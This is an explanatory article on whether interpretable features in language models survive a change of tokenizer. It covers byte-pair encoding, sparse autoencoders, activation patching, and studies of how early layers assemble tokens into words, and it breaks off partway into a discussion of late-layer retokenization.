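# Whether interpretable features in language models survive a change of tokenizer

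## Tokenizers, features, and what it means for a feature to survive

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A separate procedure, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or sometimes single characters. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, and the model computes with these vectors rather than with the letters. Two models with different tokenizers therefore receive the same sentence as different sequences, often of different lengths.

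Researchers find features inside such models, which are directions in the model's internal activity that respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as legal vocabulary or an open parenthesis. Similar features turn up in many models. This may be because the features reflect language itself, so that any competent model will learn them. It may also be because many models split text into tokens in similar ways, and some use the same tokenizer. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues note in *TokSuite* (2025), Meta reused the GPT-2 tokenizer for its OPT models, and Pythia and MPT-7B-8k both use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B. A feature common to Pythia and MPT-7B-8k could therefore come from the text or from how their shared tokenizer splits it.

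### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from a data-compression method so that translation models could handle words missing from their vocabulary. BPE starts with single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary and counts again. It never merges symbols across a word boundary. The final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one symbol per merge.

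One toy corpus in their paper has four words: *low* (5 times), *lower* (2), *newest* (6) and *widest* (3). A dot here marks the end of each word. The most frequent pairs are e+s, s+t and t+·, which each occur nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. If ties go to the pair that comes earliest in the word, the procedure creates "es", then "est", then "est·". The next most frequent pair is l+o, which occurs seven times, so the procedure creates "lo" and then "low". These five merges increase the vocabulary from eleven symbols to sixteen.

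To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word *lowest*, which is absent from the corpus, becomes "low" and "est·". The word *lower*, which is in the corpus but rare, becomes "low", "e", "r" and the end marker. The same procedure learns the unit "er·" from Sennrich and colleagues' second toy corpus (*low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*), so it splits *lower* into "low" and "er·". The splits depend on how frequent strings are in the tokenizer's training text. Frequent strings are often stems and endings, but the procedure has no rule for identifying them.

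Commercial tokenizers diverge in the same way, and they also differ in algorithm, vocabulary size and the rules for first splitting text into rough pieces. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that *antidisestablishmentarianism* becomes five tokens with Gemini's tokenizer, six with GPT-5's and nine with that of the first two Llama generations. The position of the cuts can matter more than their number. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("day count") with a misplaced space, so that it begins with *güns*. The tokenizer of the multilingual model mBERT cuts this into "gün" and "s", which leaves the word for "day" whole. Llama-3.2's tokenizer cuts it into "gü" and "ns", so no token corresponds to "day".

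Even a single vocabulary allows many cuts. *LangMAP* (2026) defines the segmentations of a string $s$ as all the sequences of vocabulary items that spell $s$ when joined end to end:

$$\mathcal{T}_V(s) = \{\, v \in V^* : g(v) = s \,\}$$

Here $V^*$ is the set of all token sequences over the vocabulary $V$, and $g$ joins the tokens of a sequence into a string. The canonical segmentation is the one the tokenizer's rules select. With the sixteen symbols above, *lowest* and its end marker have twelve segmentations, since there are three ways to spell "low" and four to spell "est·". The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). A BPE tokenizer always returns the same sequence for the same text, so ordinary training uses only canonical segmentations.

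### Byte-level BPE and byte-level models

Computers store text as bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while *ü* takes two. Modern BPE usually starts from the 256 byte values instead of from characters, so it can fall back on single bytes to represent any text in any script. This is usually called byte-level BPE. According to *TokDrift* (2025), most language models split text into chunks and then apply byte-level BPE, and *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes 50 of its 54 tokenizers as byte-level.

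The name "byte-level BPE" refers only to the starting symbols. After tens of thousands of merges, the vocabulary consists of words and word fragments, and a model that uses it is a subword model. A byte-level model uses no merges and reads and predicts single bytes. ByT5, for example, has a vocabulary of 259 items, compared with more than 256,000 for the largest tokenizers in *TokSuite*, and it reads *gün* as four bytes. Two models with different byte-level BPE tokenizers receive different word pieces, but a byte-level model receives none, which makes it a much harsher test of whether features depend on them.

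### The residual stream and its features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer $\ell$, with some detail omitted here, as

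$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

$h_0$ is the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention module in layer $k$, which brings in information from other positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small network that transforms each position separately. A word split into three tokens occupies three positions, and only attention can combine them. Much of this combining, which researchers call detokenization, happens in the early layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every item in the vocabulary. The tokenizer therefore determines what enters the stream and what must come out of it, but constrains the middle layers less.

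Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for features among directions. If $\phi$ is the direction of a feature, $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in $h$. Superposition complicates the search, because models appear to store more features than the stream has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea that concepts correspond to linear directions as hypotheses with partial support.

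The standard tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on a model's activations. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature strengths $c$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

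$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is one feature direction $f_i$, and $M$ normally has more rows than $x$ has dimensions. For Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, a dictionary of twice that size holds 1,024 features. Training adjusts $M$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

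The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero; a larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every $f_i$ at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the numbers in $c$ and stretch the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making $c$ sparser. Later SAEs often use separate matrices for the encoder and decoder. The resulting dictionary depends on such choices and on the SAE's random starting point, so a feature missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model.

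Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that is active on apostrophes. Deleting it mainly makes the model less likely to predict "s" next, as in *let's*. If a tokenizer treats *'s* as a single token, *let's* contains no separate apostrophe to trigger the feature and no lone "s" to predict. A feature therefore counts as surviving if researchers find it again after the tokenizer changes, with the same triggers in the text and the same effect on what the model writes, even if the tokens involved are different.

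### Activation patching

A feature's triggers can be read from a list of examples, but measuring its effect requires an intervention, usually activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define this as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs. In the first, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to "Paris", and in the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and one position the experimenter inserts the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If the model still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues patch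 individual SAE features by adding $(\bar{c}_i - c_i) f_i$ to the activation, where $\bar{c}_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the saved run and $c_i$ is its strength in the current one. Patching between two segmentations of the same text is harder because their token positions don't line up. The natural place to compare them is the last token of a word, because the model has not read the whole word until then.

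### Universality and its rival explanation

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features or mechanisms. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations also converge. They consider the strong form less well supported and expect the degree of convergence to depend on model size, architecture and training data. The tokenizer may also affect convergence, and two hypotheses about its role make different predictions.

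According to the independence hypothesis, once the early layers have assembled words and phrases, the model computes with properties of the text that don't depend on how it was tokenized. The same features should then appear in the middle layers whatever the tokenizer, even in a model that reads bytes, and any differences should be in the first and last layers.

Under the artifact hypothesis, tokenization helps create the features. Two models may both have a feature for a common word because both vocabularies contain that word as a single token. Models should then have fewer matching features as their vocabularies diverge, including in the middle layers. The drop should be largest for features that represent strings that are one token in one vocabulary and several in the other.

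Neither hypothesis has to hold for every feature. A feature for a particular word could depend on the vocabulary while a feature for French text, or for sarcasm, does not. Even when two models share a tokenizer, their features match imperfectly because the models start from different random weights. To support the artifact hypothesis, a study would have to show that features match less well when the tokenizer changes than when only the starting weights differ.

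### Three tests of survival

The mildest test runs one trained model on the same text segmented in two ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) points out that every segmentation decodes to the same string, so any difference in the output comes from the segmentation alone. The weights stay fixed, so one SAE dictionary serves for both runs and features don't have to be matched between models. If a feature for "day" is active on both "gün" and "g", "ü", "n", then more than one segmentation can activate it. That result wouldn't settle where the feature came from, because the model formed it during training on canonical tokens and may only have learned to tolerate unusual segmentations. If the feature is inactive on the split version, it might depend on the token, or the model might process the sequence poorly because it is unlike anything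 in its training.

A stronger intervention, tokenizer transfer, replaces the tokenizer of a trained model and trains the model further. Once the model has adapted to the new segmentation, unfamiliarity can no longer explain the loss of a feature. If old features keep their triggers and effects, they do not need the old vocabulary to work. They may still have formed because of it, since the new model inherits most of its weights and further training is unlikely to discard useful features. Further training also changes features by itself, so to attribute a lost feature to the tokenizer, an experimenter needs a second copy of the model that received the same extra training with the old tokenizer.

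Testing whether a feature would have formed under a different segmentation requires separate models, each trained from the start with its own tokenizer. If the feature appears in two such models, neither particular vocabulary was necessary for it, although two subword vocabularies may still share the items that matter. The models should be the same in every other respect, which makes released models poorly suited to this test. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 also differ in architecture, training data and length of training. They instead trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and initialisation, changing only the tokenizer.

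Even in that design, the models saw different amounts of text. Each of the fourteen trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the model with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 for the one with Gemma-2's. Giving them all the same text would have required different numbers of training steps, and Altıntaş and colleagues thought that would distort the comparison more. Picking models that predict text equally well does not solve the problem either. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) proves that no score for predictions can at once rate only the true distribution best, give identical predictions identical scores, and rank untrained models with different tokenizers as equal. A difference in features between two models with different tokenizers may therefore reflect how much text each one saw or how well it learned, as well as how its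 text was tokenized.

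## How early layers assemble tokens into words

The pieces of a split word often mean nothing by themselves. Llama 2's tokenizer splits *northeastern* into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). It splits *Hawaii* into two tokens and *hawaii* into four. Detokenization combines such pieces into one representation at the word's last token. If it worked perfectly, the vector at that position would be the same however the tokenizer split the word, and so would any features computed from it.

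The term "detokenization" dates from 2022, when researchers found MLP neurons in a transformer's early layers that were active on the last token of a multi-token word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) recounts the example of a neuron that responded to *Libertarian*, which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Later work treats detokenization as the first stage of a model's processing.

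In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to compounds such as *social security*, whose two words mean something different apart. For each of 21 compounds, they found neurons that were active on the pair but rarely when either word had a different neighbour. On more varied text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model, for example, is active on both *prime factors* and *International Coven*. A single neuron therefore cannot identify a phrase, but a group can. The summed activity of three neurons in one layer separated *social security* almost perfectly from every other token sequence they observed. This is a case of superposition, which suits phrases because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so the features for different sequences never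 have to be active together.

The compounds also show that detokenization does more than rejoin words that the tokenizer has split. Even a tokenizer that kept every word whole would split *social security* into two tokens, and combining them would still be useful to the model.

### What the last token of a word represents

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for representations of whole words in the activations of Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model. They took 10,000 English words that its tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then separated words from nonwords by comparing each last-token activation with the four most similar ones in a training set. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers, then rose steeply and peaked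 at 89% in layer 13. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last token of longer words. Those tokens also frequently follow the tokens before them, so familiar token sequences alone do not explain the 89%.

An activation could signal that a word is complete without identifying which word it is. To test whether it also identifies the word, Kaplan and colleagues split words that have their own token, for example *cats* into "ca" and "ts", and kept the preceding 100 tokens of the original text. They then used the logit lens, a method that finds the vocabulary item whose vector best matches an activation. Researchers normally use the model's output vectors for this, to see which token it is about to predict, but Kaplan and colleagues used the input vectors to see which word the current position represented. At layer 15, the intact word was the best match for more than 80% of the split words, and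 it was the best match in at least one layer for 93.2%. For typos, which also break a word into unusual tokens, the correctly spelled word was the best match in about 40% of cases at the most successful layer, and in 66% in at least one layer.

Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching in which the model generates text from an activation to show what it encodes. They inserted the last token's activation into a prompt for repeating a word and checked whether the model wrote the original word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, it did so in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation worked, either because the model had not assembled those words or because the prompt failed to elicit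 them.

The assembled vectors can also serve as vocabulary items. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into new input and output vectors, then adjusted these with a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when the new vectors were instead made by averaging the embeddings of each word's pieces. For these words, one assembled vector can replace the sequence of pieces with little loss of accuracy. However, the test excludes words that Patchscopes could not decode, so it doesn't cover the hardest cases.

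Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from an activation, to recover the current token and its neighbours at each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The probes' accuracy for the preceding tokens, and even for the current one, fell sharply in the early layers on the last token of names such as *Star Wars*, but not on other tokens. The last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. They call this drop erasure and interpret it as a trace of detokenization, in which a representation of the whole name or word replaces those of its pieces.

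In the Patchscopes result, the model could write out all the tokens of a word from its last position alone. This is still compatible with erasure if that position stores the word and the model works out its tokens again when writing it. Because erasure is local, the position of "Star" keeps its token information, and a later layer could in principle still recover how the name was split.

To find out which sequences a model treats as units, Feucht and colleagues turned erasure into a score. For a position $t$ and a token $i$ places away, they calculated

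$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}(t+i) - P^{(9)}(t+i)$$

where $P^{(\ell)}(t+i)$ is the probability that the probe for layer $\ell$ assigns to the correct token. A large $\delta$ means that information about the token has disappeared between layers 1 and 9. The score of a sequence averages these drops, counting them as positive for tokens inside the sequence and as negative for tokens outside it. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8B it extracted about 900, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. Many of the others were longer expressions, such as *gold medalists* and *by per capita income*.

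Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so its early layers have fewer words to put together. This suggests that the units a model assembles depend partly on what its tokenizer has already joined. The evidence is weak, because the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the texts, and the two models differ in more than their tokenizers.

### How attention finds the other pieces

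A token such as "iens" can only become part of *sapiens* if attention brings in information from "sap". Kamoda and colleagues showed that part of this process is visible in the weights of GPT-2, without running the model on any text. In the first layer, the input at each position is the token's embedding $e$ plus a vector $p$ for the position, scaled by a normalisation factor $\sigma$. The score that determines how much attention position $i$ pays to position $j$ therefore expands into separate terms. The term that depends on both tokens is

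$$T^{ee}_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix belonging to one attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention module. Kamoda and colleagues calculated this term for a chosen token against all 50,257 items in GPT-2's vocabulary. For "iens", head 7 gives the highest value to " sap", with its leading space, and the second highest to "Al", which completes *Aliens*. For " Jackson" the highest values go to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Over the whole vocabulary, head 7 was also the best of the twelve heads at ranking frequent token pairs above rare ones. Head 1 mostly favours earlier copies of the same token, which is no help in assembling a word.

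Two other terms depend only on position. One rises steadily towards the current token and the other oscillates, and their sum favours nearby tokens. A head with both tendencies attends to nearby tokens that often occur with the current one. Kamoda and colleagues note that this is only a partial explanation. They did not find what switches the process off when a word has its own token and does not need to be joined to its neighbour. Their analysis also covers only the first layer of the smallest GPT-2.

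The connection between " sap" and "iens" is useful only because GPT-2's tokenizer splits *sapiens* into those two tokens. A model with a different vocabulary needs different connections. The weights that join tokens are therefore specific to a tokenizer, while the representations they produce are more likely to be shared across models.

Kaplan and colleagues observed the same step in Llama-2-7B on real text. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attended more to the first token than single-token words attended to the word before them. In later layers, it attended less to the first token than single-token words did to the preceding word. The model seems to make little use of the first token after it has assembled the word.

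### Canonicity and failed splits

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated which components of the network join the tokens, and why they sometimes fail. They began with 8,933 English words that Llama-2-7B's vocabulary contains as single tokens. They ran the model on each word intact and again with the word split into smaller tokens, usually without any surrounding text. The intact word provides a target, since a split word that the model has assembled correctly should end up with nearly the same representation. Busigin and Pinter call the similarity between the two canonicity:

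$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{\text{split}}_{n-2},\; h^{\text{intact}}_{n-2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers, and each $h$ is the residual stream at the last token of the word. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer $n-2$ is the second-to-last layer (Layer 30 in Llama-2-7B). They chose it because similarity at that layer best predicts the model's behaviour. The final layer reshapes the vector for the next prediction.

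Two splits of the same word can have very different results. When the model receives *advanced* as "ad" and "vanced", it continues with words such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When it receives "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of *draft* or *diet*. *Shown* has a canonicity of 0.96 when split into "sh" and "own" but only 0.29 as "show" and "n", and *median* has 0.92 as "med" and "ian" but 0.26 as "media" and "n". In several of these examples, the split that fails begins with a recognisable word. Busigin and Pinter chose the examples from the words with the largest differences between splits, so they may not be typical. They do show that a linguistically sensible split is not necessarily easier for the model to undo.

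To see how common failures are, Busigin and Pinter ranked all the splits by canonicity and divided them into fifths. In the top fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.97, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the intact word in 78% of cases. In the bottom fifth, it was the same in only 24%. Some of the changes in the top fifth are probably minor, because a small shift in probability can reverse the order of two close candidates. The predictions in the bottom fifth differed far more overall.

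Canonicity compares a split word with the model's own representation of the intact word. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model might represent the same meaning in a different direction, in which case the split would count as a failure even if later layers could use that representation.

### Separating attention from the MLP

To trace the mechanism, Busigin and Pinter paired each failed split with a successful one that shares one of its tokens. *Poor*, split into "po" and "or", has a canonicity of 0.91, while *error*, split into "err" and "or", has 0.48. At the last position, both runs start with the same vector, the embedding of "or". They can diverge there only if attention brings in different information from "po" and "err".

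The other design keeps the first token the same. *Folder*, split into "fo" and "lder", has a canonicity of 0.94, while *food*, split into "fo" and "od", has 0.51. Attention receives the same "fo" in both runs, so the difference must come mainly from the last token's own embedding and from what the MLP does with it. There were 6,409 pairs with the same last token and 6,254 with the same first token, and the two words in each pair differed in canonicity by at least 0.30.

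Busigin and Pinter then patched one component's output at the last position from the successful split into the failed one. If the patched component carries what matters, "err" and "or" should end up with a representation closer to that of *poor*. They reported the result as the share of the gap that the patch closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

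Each $c$ is the similarity to the intact word of the successful split, which is *poor* in this example.

For pairs with the same last token, patching the attention output of Layer 1, the model's second layer, raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to the successful split's 0.91. The model's top prediction matched that of the intact source word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. When the patch came from an unrelated word, the figure was 3.9%.

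For pairs with the same first token, patching the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. This interpretation depends on attention bringing in nearly the same information in both runs. Sharing the first token does not guarantee that, because the last token influences the attention weights. Busigin and Pinter found that the attention outputs within these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens.

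Attention in Layer 1 also carries information between separate words, so the effect might not come from detokenization. As a control, Busigin and Pinter patched between phrases such as *the cat* and *a cat*. This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

Three attention heads account for most of the attention effect, closing 39% of the gap when patched together. Their output does not yet resemble the word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the intact word's embedding. Attention supplies a small amount of information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the last token to form most of the word's representation. When Busigin and Pinter removed the Layer 1 MLP's output, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the output of any single MLP beyond Layer 3 made almost no difference.

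Kaplan and colleagues also attribute the final step to the MLPs, but they describe it as looking a word up in an internal lexicon. They split words such as *eating* into "eat" and "ing" and used the logit lens to find the MLP outputs that resembled the full word. Deleting those outputs reduced the share of words they could read from the residual stream from 85% to 18%, while deleting random ones had little effect. The test partly guarantees such a drop, because it uses the same lens to choose what to delete and to measure the effect. Their experiment with capital cities avoids this problem. When a country's name was split, Llama-2-7B named its capital in 88% of cases. This fell to 74% when they deleted random MLP outputs and to 41% when they deleted those that resembled the country's name.

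Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of a discrete lookup. They multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity changed smoothly, rising to a maximum at the normal strength and then declining. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it. Even a word retrieved in a single step could have a gradual effect as its vector became stronger. In both accounts, attention gathers information from the earlier pieces, and it is mostly the MLPs that turn it into a word. It remains open whether the MLPs store words as separate entries or use rules that cover many words.

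Whether a split succeeds can largely be detected before the middle layers. Busigin and Pinter calculated the average difference between the Layer 2 activations of successful and failed splits, then used it to score held-out words. Given one split from the top fifth and one from the bottom fifth, the score ranked them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words. A version fitted to words in Wikipedia sentences did so 97% of the time.

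### Longer words and other models

Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble. Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six tokens and compared pairs that differ only in the first token, such as *anticipation* ("ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion") and *participation* ("part", "ic", "ipa", "tion"). They copied the whole residual stream at the last position from the successful run to the failed one, one layer at a time. Once copying closes 80% of the gap between the runs, most of the necessary information has reached the last token. This happened by Layer 2 for two-token words, Layer 5 for three-token words, and Layer 6 for six-token words.

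The disadvantage of extra tokens grows slowly because middle tokens such as "Ic" relay information from the first token to later positions. To test this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the activations at the middle positions of a successful run with those from its failed partner. Both runs had the same tokens at those positions, so any damage had to come from the information the activations carried about the first token. Each position mattered during only two or three layers, and these layers were about one deeper for each successive token in the word. Replacing all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In longer words, the combined loss was greater than the sum of the losses from replacing each position separately, which suggests that one middle token can partly compensate for another.

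Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The table gives the first layer at which their patch closed 80% of the gap in eight of those models.

| Model | Tokenizer | Position encoding | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama 2 | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
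| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma 2 | rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | GPT-NeoX | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | BLOOM | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-2 | learned absolute | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | learned absolute | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | GPT-2 | learned absolute | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The number of layers a model takes to assemble tokens into words, a process called detokenization, varies with how the model represents token order. Learned absolute encoding adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens. Busigin and Pinter report that detokenization takes one to five layers with rotary encoding and five to ten with learned absolute encoding. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens, and falls between the two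 groups for short words. Busigin and Pinter suspect that a model with direct access to the distance between tokens can find the preceding token in one step, but they have not tested this.

The tokenizer does not predict the depth. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same GPT-2 tokenizer and training corpus, yet the patch reaches 80% at Layer 1 in GPT-J and Layer 5 in GPT-Neo. The models with rotary encoding use four different tokenizers, but all have a depth of one to three layers for two-token words. The comparison is limited because all five models with learned positions use the GPT-2 tokenizer, and only GPT-J combines that tokenizer with another kind of position encoding. Training the same model twice and changing only the position encoding would be a firmer test.

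These depths affect comparisons of features between models. At Layer 5, Llama-2-7B has largely assembled its four-token words, while GPT-2 XL is still far from doing so, so their features could differ at that layer even if the models later reach similar representations. BLOOM takes until Layer 17 of 30 to assemble four-token words, so the middle layers can still reflect how the tokenizer split longer words.

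Newer models can assemble words from single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into individual characters. At every layer, they listed the five vocabulary items closest to each position's activation and measured the share of the text's normal tokens that appeared anywhere in those lists. At the best layer, the share was about 96% for Gemma-2-9B, 51 to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56 to 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The share fell in all three models when they stopped letters of the same token from attending to one another in the first five layers. Removing the recovered words' directions from early layers onwards made the models answer more questions incorrectly.

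Models that recovered more words did not always handle split text better. On one set of science questions, splitting the input into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points but Llama's by 35.8, even though Llama had the higher recovery score. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. It may represent many longer words in a form that the measure misses, or it may be able to answer without fully assembling them.

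### Words without a single-token form

Busigin and Pinter's method requires a single-token version of every word to provide an intact representation for comparison. It therefore excludes rare words, technical terms and most names, which are the words that tokenizers normally split. The results for artificial splits may not carry over to these words, which could be easier or harder to assemble. *Shown* almost never appears in training as "show" and "n", whereas the usual pieces of a rare name appear together every time the name does. That should make the name easier to assemble. But the name also appears less often, so the model may never have learned to treat its pieces as a unit.

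Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested models on names from news text, 87% of which span at least two tokens. They took the activation at a name's last token and trained an extra input vector to prompt the model to write out the full name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly from that activation alone. The figure was 9% for random three-token sequences, so the models do not simply store whatever tokens came before. How often a name occurred in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had.

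When the original sentence was also available, the best model reproduced 93% of the names. The last token therefore often holds enough to identify a name in context without holding the whole name, and the model can get the rest from the earlier tokens. Those tokens still reflect how the tokenizer split the name. Morand and colleagues did not compare different segmentations of the same name, so their result does not show whether the representation depends on where the name is split.

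A transformer can undo much of the tokenizer's splitting before its middle layers, but how much depends on the word and where it is split. A feature for *advanced* should respond to "ad" and "vanced" almost as it does to the intact word, but it may not respond at all to "advance" and "d". The independence hypothesis therefore has a plausible mechanism for common words whose pieces the model can recombine. For rare names, the artifact hypothesis remains a serious possibility, because the model may never combine the pieces into a single representation.

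## How late layers turn word-level representations back into tokens

A model that has assembled a representation of *stragglers* can write the word in one step only if the word is a single token in its vocabulary. Otherwise it must write the word's pieces one at a time. Researchers place retokenization, the conversion of a word-level representation into a prediction of the next token, in the late layers. The evidence for it comes from studies of what layers at different depths do and studies of words and answers that span several tokens.

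### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that a transformer's layers work in four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers join nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the following layers build features such as sentiment or the intended sense of an ambiguous word.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many components jointly turn these features into candidates for the next token.
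4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that the prediction no longer needs and make unlikely tokens less probable.

They present this as a hypothesis, based on sixteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and most of the damage came from changes at the two ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined the predictions of some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, so some of these layers can probably work in either order.

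This shows that the ends of the network differ from the middle, but not what the ends do. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that later layers need to process the current token properly. Deleting the first layer would therefore ruin predictions even if every word in the text were a single token.

Attention patterns give more specific evidence for detokenization. In early layers, tokens attend mostly to close neighbours, and this preference weakens with depth. Lad and colleagues also found a head in an early layer of Pythia-2.8B that responds to long words. When the last four tokens of a sequence formed one word, such as *refurbishments*, the final token attended most strongly to the first of the four. The head did not show this pattern on random tokens.

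To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to decide whether a word such as *bank* has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. Even the best probes were only in the low 60s in percent accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so this is weak evidence about how well the middle layers represent meaning. They also applied the usual logit lens, which uses the model's output vectors, and found that the predicted probability remained spread over many tokens through the early and middle layers. Some information about meaning is therefore present before the probability concentrates on a next token.

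The commitment begins around the midpoint. From there, the predictions become more concentrated, and their KL divergence from the model's final prediction falls steadily. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

Part of this change could come from the logit lens itself. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, point out that intermediate layers may encode information in different directions from the final layer, which the lens would then misread. They used the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction to each layer's activation $h_\ell$ first:

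$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

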